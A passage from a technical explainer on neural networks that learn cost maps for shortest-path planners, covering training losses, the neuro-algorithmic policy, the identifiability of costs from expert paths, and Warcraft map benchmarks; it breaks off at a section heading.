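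In the example, the loss is 5 − 3 = 2 and the gradient is (−1, 1). Learning stops when the lead reaches ε, which Berden and colleagues set to 0.1. A positive ε prevents a network from reaching the minimum loss by setting every cost to zero. When Berden and colleagues removed the limit on the lead, so that training kept widening every lead, the normalized regret on a 5 by 5 grid rose from 0.060 to 0.243.

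LAVA needs only the expert's solutions, which suits imitation learning, but shortest paths are its weakest application. It must list the neighbours of every training solution beforehand, and the algebra for this step is slow for shortest paths. Although the 5 by 5 grid was the smallest of the three test problems, it took LAVA the longest. Berden and colleagues suggest that LAVA may not be the best method for such problems, which already have fast solvers.

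Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, start from the true costs instead. Only the proportions between costs affect the plan, while errors are more expensive when the true costs are large. Their loss, WISE, reflects both facts:

‖c‖ · ‖w − c/‖c‖‖².

With WISE, the network learns to predict the true costs scaled to a vector of length 1, and examples with large costs have more influence on training. For the true costs (9, 1) the target is (0.99, 0.11), and for (4.1, 4.0) it is (0.72, 0.70). This scaling discards the absolute size of the costs but keeps the ratios between them, even for cells that no good route would cross. If the same observation can occur with different true costs, the ideal prediction is proportional to their average.

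### How the methods compare

The table shows each method applied to the two routes. Blackbox differentiation and the identity method use a loss on the path. The last column gives the point where corrections stop when the true lead is 8.

| Method | Training data | Solves per example | Where learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox differentiation | expert's path | 2 | lead just above 0 |
| Noise with Fenchel-Young loss | expert's path | 1 per draw | never quite; fades as the lead outgrows the noise |
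| Identity, absolute difference | expert's path | 1 | lead just above 0 |
| SPO+ | true costs | 1, plus 1 beforehand | lead of 4 |
| LAVA | expert's path | 0, after listing neighbours | lead of 0.1 |
| WISE | true costs | 0 | costs in the ratio 9 to 1 |

An earlier computational study cited by Gupta and Huang found that SPO+ and the Fenchel-Young loss were best or nearly best on every problem it tested, while blackbox differentiation performed poorly. Gupta and Huang suspect that blackbox differentiation's optimistic bias and the large λ its designers recommend may explain this. In their own test with a model that could not represent the true costs, however, all three methods still had some avoidable regret no matter how much data they received.

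In the most recent comparison, Wan and Liu tested WISE against SPO+, the Fenchel-Young loss, blackbox differentiation and LAVA on a 5 by 5 grid. WISE trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods. Its regret was lower when the true relationship was linear, like the model, and similar when it was strongly non-linear.

These rankings apply only loosely to policies that plan from camera images. Both Berden and colleagues and Wan and Liu trained linear models on a graph with 40 edges, and a deep network is much less likely than a linear model to be too simple for its task. The benchmarks also rank methods by regret, so the top method's cost map can still be badly wrong away from the best route. SPO+ and WISE also require true costs for training, which are usually unavailable when a policy learns from demonstrations.

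### Planners made of network layers

A designer can also replace the exact algorithm with something that has a useful gradient, instead of finding a substitute gradient for it. One way is to relax the problem by allowing blends of routes and adding a term (ε/2)‖y‖² that favours them. For the costs (3, 5) and ε = 4, the relaxed solution is (0.75, 0.25), and it shifts gradually as the costs change. Sahoo and colleagues show that their identity method corresponds to the loosest relaxation, in which y can be any list of numbers. The solution is then −w/ε, and its derivative with respect to the costs w is the negative identity matrix scaled by 1/ε. They use this relaxation only to compute the gradient, and the plan still comes from the exact solver.

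The value iteration network (Tamar and colleagues, 2016) also approximates the planning. Value iteration sweeps repeatedly over the map, recomputing each cell's lowest total cost to the goal from its neighbours' totals, until the totals stop changing. Each update uses only neighbouring cells, so a convolution (a standard layer for images) followed by a maximum can imitate a sweep, with rewards in place of costs. The network stacks a fixed number of these sweeps and passes the resulting values near the agent to a final layer, which outputs a probability for each action. Training compares these probabilities with the expert's action and uses the ordinary gradient.

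The gradient is useful because the values change before the plan does. On the nine-cell grid from the first section, the lowest total to the goal is 4 from the cell below the agent and 5 from the cell to its right. If the final layer makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to minus its total, "down" has a probability of 73 per cent. Raising the bottom middle cell from 1 to 1.5 leaves the best route unchanged but reduces that probability to 62 per cent, which changes the loss.

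A value iteration network needs no solver calls and no true costs, but it doesn't guarantee that the action follows from the lowest-cost path. Information travels one cell per sweep, so a corner-to-corner route on a map of 30 by 30 cells needs nearly 60 sweeps. With fewer, the values near the agent don't yet depend on the goal. Training also sets the convolution weights, which determine how a cell's reward combines with the values around it. In a policy that runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a cell with a cost of 2 adds exactly 2 to every path through it, but here the effect of that number depends on the learned weights. An engineer therefore can't check the decision by adding up the displayed numbers along a route.

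## How does a complete policy of this kind work, and what do its costs show?

The neuro-algorithmic policy of Vlastelica and colleagues runs an exact planner, so an engineer can check its decisions by adding up costs along a route. As a complete policy, it takes two frames of a video game and outputs a move, so it must also determine where the agent is, where it should go, and what each map cell will cost at each moment.

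### A cost map for every time step

Moving obstacles can make the planning problem very large. For example, a game might have a grid of 5 by 10 cells in which eight columns each contain one box, and each box can be in any of five positions. A graph with one node for every possible state of this game would need 50 · 5⁸ nodes, or about 19.5 million.

Vlastelica and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the state has two separate parts: the agent's position, which only the agent's actions affect, and the rest, here the boxes, which change regardless of what the agent does. The graph then needs only one node for each position of the agent, 50 in total. The costs represent the boxes and may differ from one time step to the next, so the cost network produces one cost map for each of the next T steps, where T is the planning horizon. With a horizon of 10, the planner receives 500 numbers.

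The theory behind the policy specifies the correct costs. A move has an infinite cost at time t if a box blocks it then. Any other move costs c_max − r, where r is the reward for the move and c_max is an upper limit on rewards, which keeps the costs positive. If the obstacles move at random, r is the average reward. The lowest-cost path is then the best fixed sequence of moves, but an agent that can wait to see what an obstacle does may do better. In practice, the network assigns costs to cells instead of moves. Because the agent has five actions, this cuts the number of costs by a factor of five.

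Dijkstra's algorithm does not represent time, so the planner runs it on a time-expanded graph, where each node is a cell at a particular time step. Edges lead from a cell at time t to a neighbouring cell or the same cell at time t + 1. Staying in the same cell represents waiting. A plan is a path from the start cell at time 1 to the goal cell at time T.

A corridor of three cells is enough to show the effect. A fox stands in the left cell and wants the jewel in the right cell, and a box will cross the middle cell at time 2. Suppose the network predicts these costs:

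| Cell | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (fox) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Right (jewel) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three plans reach the jewel by time 4. Going right twice and then waiting costs 1 + 20 + 0 + 0 = 21. Going right, waiting in the middle and going right again costs 1 + 20 + 1 + 0 = 22. Waiting first and then going right twice costs 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, so the planner selects this plan.

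A single cost map for all time steps could not produce this plan. If the middle cell cost 20 throughout, going right at once would cost 21 and waiting first would cost 22, so the fox would walk into the box. The same would happen with any other positive costs, because the fox has to cross the middle cell either way and waiting only adds to the total.

### From two frames to a move

The policy receives two successive frames because one frame shows where a box is but not how fast it is moving. The cost network is a ResNet18, a standard image network, with its last layers removed. A convolution turns its output into costs, and taking the absolute value makes them nonnegative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. A pooling layer then gives each grid cell the largest value in the corresponding part of the image.

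A second ResNet18 estimates, for each cell, the probability that it is the start (the agent's current position) and the probability that it is the goal. When a game has a fixed goal, such as a jewel, the network learns the goal from the expert's final position. Otherwise, it learns from the cells that the expert visits between T and 2T steps later. It then proposes an intermediate goal, so the network makes part of the route choice instead of the planner.

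The cost network learns from the difference between the planned path and the expert's path, using blackbox differentiation. The planner uses the expert's real start and goal during this training, and predicted ones only when the policy plays by itself.

During play, the planner returns a path covering the whole horizon. The policy looks up the action that leads from the path's first cell to its second, takes it, and discards the rest of the path. It then receives a new frame and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model-predictive control.

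### The margin on the expert's path

Blackbox differentiation stops correcting the costs as soon as the expert's path has the lowest total cost, even by a tiny amount. To widen this margin, Vlastelica and colleagues add α/2 to the cost of every cell and time step on the expert's path during training and subtract α/2 from all the others. In their experiments, α was 0.15 or 0.2.

All paths in the time-expanded graph have T nodes, so the size of the resulting lead depends only on how many time steps another path differs from the expert's. If it differs at k steps, the handicap gives it an advantage of k · α, and the corrections stop only once the expert's path costs less by more than k · α. When α is 0.2, a plan that deviates for one step must cost at least 0.2 more than the expert's, and one that deviates for ten steps must cost at least 2 more.

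This makes the plan less sensitive to small errors in the costs, but the lead depends on the designers' choice of α and the number of steps, not on how dangerous the alternative is. In the corridor, a collision ends the game, so the correct cost of the middle cell at time 2 is infinite. Suppose that training adjusts only this cost and keeps the others as in the table. The expert waits first, which costs 3 in total. Going right at once differs from this plan at two time steps, so it must cost more than 3.4. The corrections therefore stop when the middle cell costs just over 2.4, compared with 1 for a harmless cell.

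The margin can also push the costs away from the correct ones. Suppose the fox stands on open floor and the jewel is one cell to the right and one cell down. With the correct costs, going right and then down ties with going down and then right, but the expert takes only one of these paths. The training loss reaches zero only if the expert's plan leads by more than α, so one of two identical empty cells must cost more than the other. If the expert breaks ties in a regular way, for instance because its program always examines the neighbours in the same order, the network can learn this pattern as a difference in cost. Someone looking at the map might then mistake the higher cost for a hazard.

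### How well the policy plays

Vlastelica and colleagues tested the policy on four games, including Crash Jewel Hunt, which they built themselves. In this game, a fox starts in the leftmost column of a grid and must reach a jewel in the rightmost column, while wooden boxes slide down the columns in between and reappear at the top. Touching a box ends the game. The start, the goal, and the speeds, sizes and positions of the boxes vary between levels.

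The other three games come from ProcGen, a benchmark suite in which a program generates the levels. In Maze, the agent looks for a goal among fixed walls. In Leaper, it has to get past moving obstacles and cross a river on floating logs. In Chaser, it must collect every orb without touching a spider. The experts took 150 steps on average to do this.

For the first three games, the expert was a planner. Vlastelica and colleagues simulated how everything in each level would move, assigned costs to the cells by hand, and applied Dijkstra's algorithm. For Chaser, most of the demonstrations came from human players.

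They compared the policy with three others:

- Behaviour cloning used a ResNet18 trained on the same demonstrations to output actions directly.
- PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned by playing for 200 million time steps.
- DrAC is a version of PPO that alters the training images so that the agent copes better with new levels. Vlastelica and colleagues ran all its variants and kept the best result.

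In the abstract of the published paper, Vlastelica and colleagues claim a "considerable improvement" in generalization when training data are scarce. In their February 2021 preprint, they report that the policy solved nearly 80 per cent of unseen Maze levels after training on only 100 levels. PPO and DrAC did not reach that rate even with 1,000. When the neuro-algorithmic policy was trained on 1,000 levels, it matched a PPO agent trained on 200,000.

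In Crash Jewel Hunt, the policy trained on 30 demonstrations solved a third of 1,000 unseen levels, while behaviour cloning solved fewer than 50. The preprint gives this result for a 5 by 5 grid. An earlier workshop paper, *Discrete Planning with End-to-end Trained Neuro-algorithmic Policies* (Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius, 2020), gives the same numbers for a 5 by 10 grid, so the grid size is uncertain.

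The comparison with PPO is uneven. PPO learned from about 2,000 times as many game steps, but it had to discover good behaviour by trial and error, whereas each demonstration in Maze contained a complete solution computed from the correct costs. Behaviour cloning is the fairer comparison because it had the same demonstrations and also solved almost all of its training levels. The neuro-algorithmic policy did better on unseen levels in every game, but its designers had also built in the layout of the grid and the effect of each action. The experiments don't separate the benefit of this knowledge from the benefit of planning.

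The policy did not win everywhere. In Leaper, DrAC solved more levels, although the neuro-algorithmic policy took shorter paths.

Vlastelica and colleagues also varied the planning horizon. Their planner reuses the last predicted cost map for all later time steps, so a horizon of 1 amounts to a single static map. Shorter horizons reduced success in the games with moving obstacles, as expected from the corridor example. In Maze, where only the agent moves, longer horizons didn't help, but the policy still generalized much better than behaviour cloning, so its advantage there can't come from predicting motion.

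### What the picture of the costs shows

The claim that the predicted costs are "highly interpretable" rests on a figure from Crash Jewel Hunt. The figure shows a game frame, the directions the boxes move, and the predicted costs, which follow the boxes' future movements.

This is evidence about the network, because it was trained only on frames and the expert's paths, without the positions of the boxes or the hand-labelled costs. It still learned to raise the costs of cells that a box was about to enter. The success rates give some indirect support, because an agent that misjudged the boxes in its way would soon run into one. But they test only the costs that affect which route the agent chooses.

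Vlastelica and colleagues do not measure how closely the costs follow the boxes. They had labelled the correct costs in three of the four games to compute the expert's paths, so they could have counted how often a cell that a box was about to enter had a higher cost than the free cells around it. They also do not report whether people who saw the cost maps could predict the agent's next move or its mistakes.

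Where they define the costs, they note in a footnote that the exact costs need not be learned. This is reasonable for an agent that only has to play well, but it means that readers cannot rely on the definition to interpret the cost map. By that definition, a cell with twice the cost of another offers a correspondingly lower reward, but the trained network need not preserve such proportions.

The map also shows where and when a cost applies, but not which part of the image produced it. To raise the cost of a cell that a box will enter in two steps, for example, the network must use pixels from the box's current position, which is outside that cell.

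### What the displayed plan guarantees

The agent makes the first move of the displayed plan, and no later layer can change it. Vlastelica and colleagues stress that the solver stays optimal when embedded, so the plan is a lowest-cost path between the predicted start and goal, given the predicted costs.

Each of those predictions can be wrong. If the position network misplaces the fox by one cell, the planner returns an optimal route from the wrong cell, and an observer would see that the route starts in the wrong place. The failure is harder to spot when every route leads into a box. The network's costs are always finite, so the planner still returns a route, which looks like any other on the screen. Only its high total cost would give a warning, and only if the network had recognized the boxes.

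The later moves in a plan are provisional, because the policy plans again with each new frame. In the corridor, the plan at time 1 is to wait, then go right twice. The fox waits, and the policy receives a new frame. If the box has moved on as predicted, the new plan begins with a move to the right. If the box is slower than expected, the network may now predict a cost of 20 for the middle cell at time 3 as well. Going right would then cost 21 and waiting once more would cost 3, so the fox waits again instead of making the second move of the old plan.

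After the policy takes a step, the rest of its plan remains optimal as long as the problem stays the same. If the policy switches to a different plan, then the network has revised its costs, the predicted start or goal has changed, the horizon, now one step further ahead, includes a better route, or the two plans have equal total cost. An engineer who stores the cost maps can find out which of these happened by comparing the old predictions for a given moment with the new ones.

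One could therefore measure how much of each plan is kept in the next, for example by counting how often the second move of one plan is the first move of the next. The paper does not report this, but it shows plans from steps 5 and 110 of a game of Chaser. These are short-horizon plans towards intermediate goals, so they reveal little about how the agent will collect the remaining orbs.

### The grid that the designers supply

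Vlastelica and colleagues name two assumptions as the main limits of their method. The designers must know the graph's structure in advance, which here is a grid with five actions. This structure must also stay fixed, so that the same action in the same cell always leads to the same neighbouring cell.

This excludes the original Leaper, in which a log can carry an agent that does nothing into a different cell. Vlastelica and colleagues changed the rules so that the logs move in whole steps and the agent has to walk along with them. The policy also assumes that the surroundings change independently of the agent, which would not hold if the agent could push boxes or open doors. Even Chaser does not fully fit this assumption, because the orbs that remain depend on where the agent has been.

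These assumptions are also a large part of why the cost map is readable. Each cost has a definite place and time because people chose the cells and time steps beforehand. A robot arm or a car on an open road has no such ready-made grid, and a graph learned by the network would be much harder to display.

Cyber Valley's *From perception to constrained decisions* describes a project that this German research network funded and Georg Martius led from 2021 to 2024. Three of the five papers it lists develop solver layers in general, including the identity method of Sahoo and colleagues. The other two are the neuro-algorithmic policy paper and *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021), which continues the work on planning from images.

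Beeching, Peter and colleagues (2021), at Ubisoft and French research institutes, placed a classical graph planner above a learned policy instead of inside it. The planner chooses a route through a three-dimensional game world, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning handles the movements. Some regions of these worlds can be reached only through special actions, which a plain grid would not capture. On unseen maps, this method's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of an end-to-end agent with memory. They also describe the paths as interpretable by humans, but this applies only to the route, since an ordinary network produces the movements between its points.

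*DataSP* (2024) also learns costs from observed paths, but to predict routes rather than control an agent. It replaces the exact minimum in a shortest-path algorithm with a smooth approximation and computes the paths between all pairs of nodes together, so each training step can use many journeys. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Decision Priors for Efficient Path Planning under Partial Observability* (July 2026), a learned policy guides a classical search when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. This differs from the network of Vlastelica and colleagues, which defines the problem that the planner solves.

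## Why can very different cost maps produce the same plan?

Vlastelica and colleagues need their cost network to produce the right plans, and many different cost maps do that. Anyone who wants to interpret a learned cost map has to know how much these maps can differ. This is a question of identifiability, that is, whether the observed paths determine the costs behind them.

### A path fixes inequalities, not values

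An expert's path y* has the lowest cost under a cost map w exactly when w · y* ≤ w · y for every other valid path y. The cost maps that meet this condition form one of the cones from the section on training, and the sum of any two cost maps in a cone is also in that cone.

The nine-cell grid from the first section has a small enough cone to write down. Let the letters stand for the cells' costs:

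```
a  b  c
d  e  f
g  h  i
```

The plan ran through a, d, g, h and i. If all costs are positive, the planner chooses this route whenever five inequalities hold:

- d + g + h < b + c + f
- g < e
- g + h < e + f
- d + g < b + e
- d + g + h < b + e + f

The six remaining routes can't have the lowest total cost, because each contains every cell of a shorter route plus others. The costs of the start and goal cells, a and i, appear in none of the inequalities, so they can have any positive value. With the original costs for the other cells (2 for b and 1 for the rest), the inequalities require only that the centre cost more than 1. The plan would be the same if the centre cost 1.1 or 1,000 instead of 5.

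It is normal for many different cost maps to produce the same plan. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, consider linear problems with a bounded set of choices. If the costs come from a continuous distribution, there is almost surely a single best decision, and the costs that make it best form a cone of full dimension. From a point inside that cone, each cost can change a little, independently of the others, without changing the decision. The cone depends only on the decision, so observing the same decision again does not shrink it. A thousand demonstrations of one journey on one map therefore constrain the costs no more than one demonstration does.

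Observing other journeys on the same map helps narrow down the costs, since each adds inequalities. The costs compatible with all the observed journeys form an intersection of cones, and *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (2020) shows that this intersection is also a cone.

 

On the nine-cell grid, suppose that the expert also travels from the middle of the left side (d) to the middle of the right side (f). The expert goes round the bottom, through three cells that cost 3 in total, instead of crossing the centre, so the centre must cost more than 3. No other journey sets a higher minimum. No journey sets a maximum either, because the expert never crosses the centre, and journeys that start or end there include its cost whichever way they go. A patch of mud that costs 4 and an impassable rock would produce the same plans for every journey on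 this map.

### Changes that no journey can reveal

Some changes to a cost map leave the plan unchanged for every start and goal. One is the change of scale discussed earlier. Wan and Liu show that it also leaves the regret unchanged, so training on the regret does not determine the scale.

Another such change applies to costs on edges. Give every node u an arbitrary number p(u), called a potential, and add p(u) − p(v) to the cost of each edge from u to v. Along a path from s through u and v to g, the additions are

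[p(s) − p(u)] + [p(u) − p(v)] + [p(v) − p(g)] = p(s) − p(g).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total cost of every path from s to g changes by the same amount. For example, suppose an agent can cross a river by a bridge or a ford. Reaching the bridge costs 2 and going from there to the goal costs another 2, while the two stages by the ford cost 1 and 4. The plan uses the bridge because its total is 4, compared with 5 for the ford. If the bridge has a potential of 1 and all other nodes have 0, the stages by the bridge cost 1 and 3. The total is still 4, but the second stage now looks three times as hard as the first. Any potential that keeps the costs from becoming negative preserves the plan in the same way.

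With costs on cells, as in the neuro-algorithmic policy, most of this freedom disappears, because a cell must cost the same whichever neighbour the agent comes from. If the agent can move only up, down, left or right, one pattern remains. Colour the cells like a chessboard, add 0.5 to every black cell and subtract 0.5 from every white one. The original nine-cell map becomes

```
1.5  1.5  1.5
0.5  5.5  0.5
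1.5  0.5  1.5
```

Every route alternates between the colours, so all routes between the same two cells change by the same amount. The lower route's cost rises from 5 to 5.5, and the upper route's from 6 to 6.5. Yet some cells that had equal costs now differ by a factor of three. The pattern would not work if diagonal moves were allowed, because an agent could then reach a neighbouring cell in either one step or two.

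### One free constant for every time step

The policy of Vlastelica and colleagues plans on a time-expanded graph, in which every path visits exactly one cell at each time step. Adding a constant to all the costs for one time step adds the same amount to every path's total, so the lowest-cost path stays the same. With a horizon of ten steps, there are ten such constants, and none of them can be inferred from the paths. Sahoo and colleagues give a more general rule: if some weighted sum of the entries of the solution vector y is the same for every solution, then adding a multiple of those weights to the costs doesn't change which solution is chosen. The rule applies here because the entries for each time step always add up to 1.

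In the corridor example from the previous section, the three possible plans cost 21, 22 and 3, so the fox waits for the box to pass. If every cost at time 4 rises by 30, the plans cost 51, 52 and 33, and the fox still waits. But on a colour scale shared by all time steps, time 4 would look like the most dangerous moment in the corridor, although nothing happens then. An observer can compare the colours of cells within one time step, but the paths give no basis for comparing them between time steps.

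Even within a time step, only some of the costs matter. Six of the twelve numbers in the corridor's table are for cells that the fox can't reach in time, or that would leave it too far away to reach the jewel by time 4. Two more are for the start and the goal, which every plan includes. The remaining four affect the plan only through two differences: how much more the middle cell costs than the left cell at time 2, and how much more it costs than the right cell at time 3. The fox waits first whenever the time 2 difference is positive and larger than the time 3 difference. The differences in the table are 19 and 1, but 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same plan.

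These constants can become harmful if the planner's rules change. Suppose an engineer lets the plan end as soon as the fox reaches the jewel, instead of always running to time 4. With the original costs, waiting first still costs 3 and going at once costs 21. With 30 added at time 4, waiting first costs 33, but going at once still costs 21 because that plan ends at time 3, so the fox walks into the box. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar general result about discount factors, which set how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Rewards that are indistinguishable under one discount factor can lead to different best behaviour under another.

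### What richer observations would establish

Many theorems in inverse reinforcement learning assume much better evidence than a set of paths. In these theorems, the expert chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher long-term value, and the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state. From these probabilities, the observer can work out how strongly the expert prefers one action to another.

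Even this does not determine the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for any function v on the states, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (the average of v over the next state)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, λ is the strength of the randomness, and γ is the discount factor. The function v plays the part of the potential in the bridge example. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. Nine cells with four actions each have 36 rewards. The probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so they supply only 27 independent numbers, which leaves nine free.

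*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in this setting, rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ essentially only by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined wherever the expert never goes.

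Cao and colleagues also give a test for rewards that depend only on the state, like costs on cells. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and chains of links form groups. If every action has a certain outcome, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states belong to one group. On a grid where the agent must move up, down, left or right at each step, linked cells have the same chessboard colour, so there are two groups. In a time-expanded graph, linked cells belong to the same time step, so there are at least as many groups as time steps. The rewards are therefore not identifiable up to a constant in either case, for the same reasons as in the numerical examples.

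### Which extra data narrow the set

The expert's behaviour doesn't reveal the potential because each choice depends on the immediate reward combined with the value of what follows. Observing the same preferences under different conditions can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same rewards, but with different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true rewards into the same new rewards, because both experts' behaviour then fits the new rewards as well as the true ones.

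In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check the condition using a matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. They tested this on a grid of 100 cells where moves sometimes went astray, with a different error rate for each expert. The condition held, and they recovered the rewards up to a constant. They also did so when only the discount factor differed between experts.

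Their negative result is more relevant to moving obstacles. If part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the rewards, even up to a constant. The agent can't avoid a cost that depends only on that part of the state, so the cost never affects its behaviour. The neuro-algorithmic policy assumes that obstacles move independently of the agent. A cost added to every cell whenever the boxes are in a particular arrangement would therefore not show in the agent's behaviour.

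The ambiguity need not harm the agent. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid in which random wind pushed the agent. Observing four experts under different wind patterns did not identify the rewards, and adding more experts did not help. But an agent trained on the recovered rewards still behaved optimally under a new wind pattern. An agent can therefore perform well in new conditions even if its rewards wrongly describe what the expert wanted.

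Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who always take a best action, which is closer to learning from shortest paths. They treat differences of scale and constant shifts as a choice of units, and separate these from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. For a shortest-path planner, however, a constant shift can change the plan, as the add-min repair showed. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always goes to cell x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a cell y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer also learns something about their relative value.

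Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can design any environment, the number of experiments needed to estimate the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. In their simulations, the experimenter could only move walls in mazes of 10 by 10 cells, where the rewards ranged from 0 to 10. With a single maze, the best method they tried had an error of more than 5 on its worst cell.

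### One network for thousands of maps

A cost network learns from many maps, and each new map works like one of these experiments. This is the best argument against the claim that learned costs are arbitrary. The cone for a single map lets each cell have its own cost, but one network has to fit thousands of maps built from the same few terrain types.

Suppose the network gives every grass cell one cost and every water cell another. On one map, the expert takes a detour that replaces a single water cell with three grass cells, so water costs more than three times as much as grass. On another, the detour would need five grass cells and the expert crosses the water, so water costs less than five times as much. On a third, the expert crosses two water cells instead of eight grass cells, which lowers the upper limit to four. With enough varied maps, we can determine the ratio as precisely as we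 like. The assumption also rules out the chessboard pattern, which would give two grass cells different costs.

Rolland and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The weights are easier to identify when there are fewer features. One of their examples is a 400-state model of a firm whose productivity changes independently of its decisions. Identifying the rewards in general would require a matrix of rank 799, but the rank is only 552. If the reward must be a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, however, two experts are enough to determine it exactly.

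The reply is therefore strongest for the relative costs of terrain types that experts have to choose between. It doesn't fix the scale of the costs, which can change even from one image to the next. A network that gives grass and water costs of 1 and 3.5 in bright images, and 2 and 7 in dark ones, plans correctly in both. The margin that Vlastelica and colleagues add during training sets a lower limit on the scale, but no upper limit. The reply also doesn't rule out adding a constant to all the costs at a given time step. Their network has a separate output for each step, so it could add 30 to all the costs for time 4 in every image without changing the plan.

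The expert's paths set only a lower limit on the cost of terrain it always avoids, like the centre of the nine-cell grid. If the longest detour round a rock in the training data replaces one rock cell with nine grass cells, rock may cost 10 or 10,000 times as much as grass. The paths also cannot separate the costs of terrain types that always occur together. Suppose water appears only at fords, each with a step down on either side, and no other route uses the steps. Every crossing then includes two steps and one water cell, so the paths constrain only their total cost. Costs of 1 per step and 5 for water total 7, as do costs of 3 per step and 1 for water, but the second map makes the steps look like the hazard.

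The argument also assumes that the network gives a terrain type the same cost wherever it appears. In the theorem of Rolland and colleagues, people choose the features in advance. A deep network learns its own features, which can depend on much of the image, so it may give two patches of grass different costs because of something elsewhere in the image. Training corrects this only when it leads to a wrong path.

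There may be no single set of costs that explains the paths human experts choose. *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours* (2026) notes that it is often impossible to make every observed path a shortest path, particularly for travellers, whose preferences differ. Zimmermann and Frejinger warn that the only costs that satisfy all the shortest-path inequalities may then be uninformative, such as zero everywhere. The usual remedy is to let observed paths cost slightly more than the shortest ones while keeping the total excess as small as possible. The resulting costs are a compromise between the travellers' preferences and may not describe those of any one traveller.

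## How close do learned costs come to the true ones?

In some experiments, researchers choose the true costs themselves and use them to compute the expert's paths. The cost network never receives these costs, but the researchers could easily compare them with the learned ones. Few studies do this. Most instead check whether the network's paths are good, which is weaker evidence about the cost map.

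### The Warcraft maps

Vlastelica and colleagues built the best-known test to try out blackbox differentiation. They generated random maps from 142 terrain tiles of the game Warcraft II, gave each terrain type a fixed cost between 0.8 and 9.2, and computed the lowest-cost path from the top left to the bottom right. For each map size, they trained a network on 10,000 map images, each paired with its lowest-cost path. The network consisted of the first five layers of ResNet18 and a pooling step that produced one cost per cell.

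On new maps of 30 by 30 cells, 94.0 per cent of the planned paths had the lowest possible true cost, compared with 96 per cent on the 12 by 12 maps. For a plain ResNet18, which output the path directly, the share fell from 23 per cent on the smaller maps to 0.0 on the larger ones. Part of this gap comes from the planner and not from the accuracy of the costs. As *DataSP* points out, a standard network can't guarantee that its output is a connected path from start to goal, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm returns one whatever the costs are.

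Large errors in the costs may also have little effect on the score. In the Warcraft maps of *Casper* (2026), grass costs 0.8 and the hardest terrain costs 9.2. Suppose a network learns the correct cost for grass but a cost of 5 for the hardest terrain. Under the true costs, a detour over grass to avoid one cell of the hardest terrain is worthwhile if it takes at most 11 cells, which cost 8.8. Under the learned costs, the limit is 6 cells, which cost 4.8. The two plans differ only where the best detour takes 7 to 11 cells. Such places may be rare, because the agent can move diagonally and usually needs few extra steps to get round an obstacle.

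High path scores are still fair evidence about the relative costs of common terrain on competing routes. A path across a 30 by 30 map has at least 30 cells and a vast number of alternatives, so a network with badly wrong cost ratios between common terrain types would often choose a worse path. The early layers of an image network also apply the same filters everywhere, so cells with the same tile and similar surroundings get similar costs. But the scores are poor evidence about terrain that good paths avoid, and no evidence about the overall scale of the costs.

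Later studies have refined the path score, but their measures still don't use the learned costs themselves. Sahoo and colleagues divide the true cost of the planned path by the lowest possible cost. *Casper* reports how many paths match the expert's exactly, how many are optimal, and how many come within 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the optimum.

*DataSP* (Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork) comes closer. It shows the learned and true cost maps side by side for 18 by 18 Warcraft maps and describes the match as close. The pictures support this, but the comparison is by eye, with no error figure. It could also hide a difference in scale if each picture has its own colour range. To measure the error, one could multiply each learned map by the factor that best fits it to the true map, then average the remaining difference for each terrain type.

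The same experiment shows how much the training paths matter. Lahoud and colleagues trained their method and blackbox differentiation on three training sets of roughly equal size, then planned from corner to corner on 1,000 new maps. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that were optimal.

| Training data | Blackbox differentiation | DataSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 maps, one optimal path each | 94.4 | 94.6 |
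| 350 maps, 30 optimal paths each | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| 350 maps, 30 imperfect paths each | 24.1 | 51.0 |

The imperfect paths came from randomly raising or lowering the terrain costs before computing the expert's path. Blackbox differentiation corrects the network whenever its path differs from the expert's, even where the expert made a mistake. DataSP instead matches how often the experts take each route, which allows for some error, but its score still fell by more than 40 points. Many of the failures may be near misses, since the test accepts only optimal paths. Even so, the high scores in the original experiment depend on an expert that never makes mistakes, unlike any human driver.

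### Capitals recovered from tours

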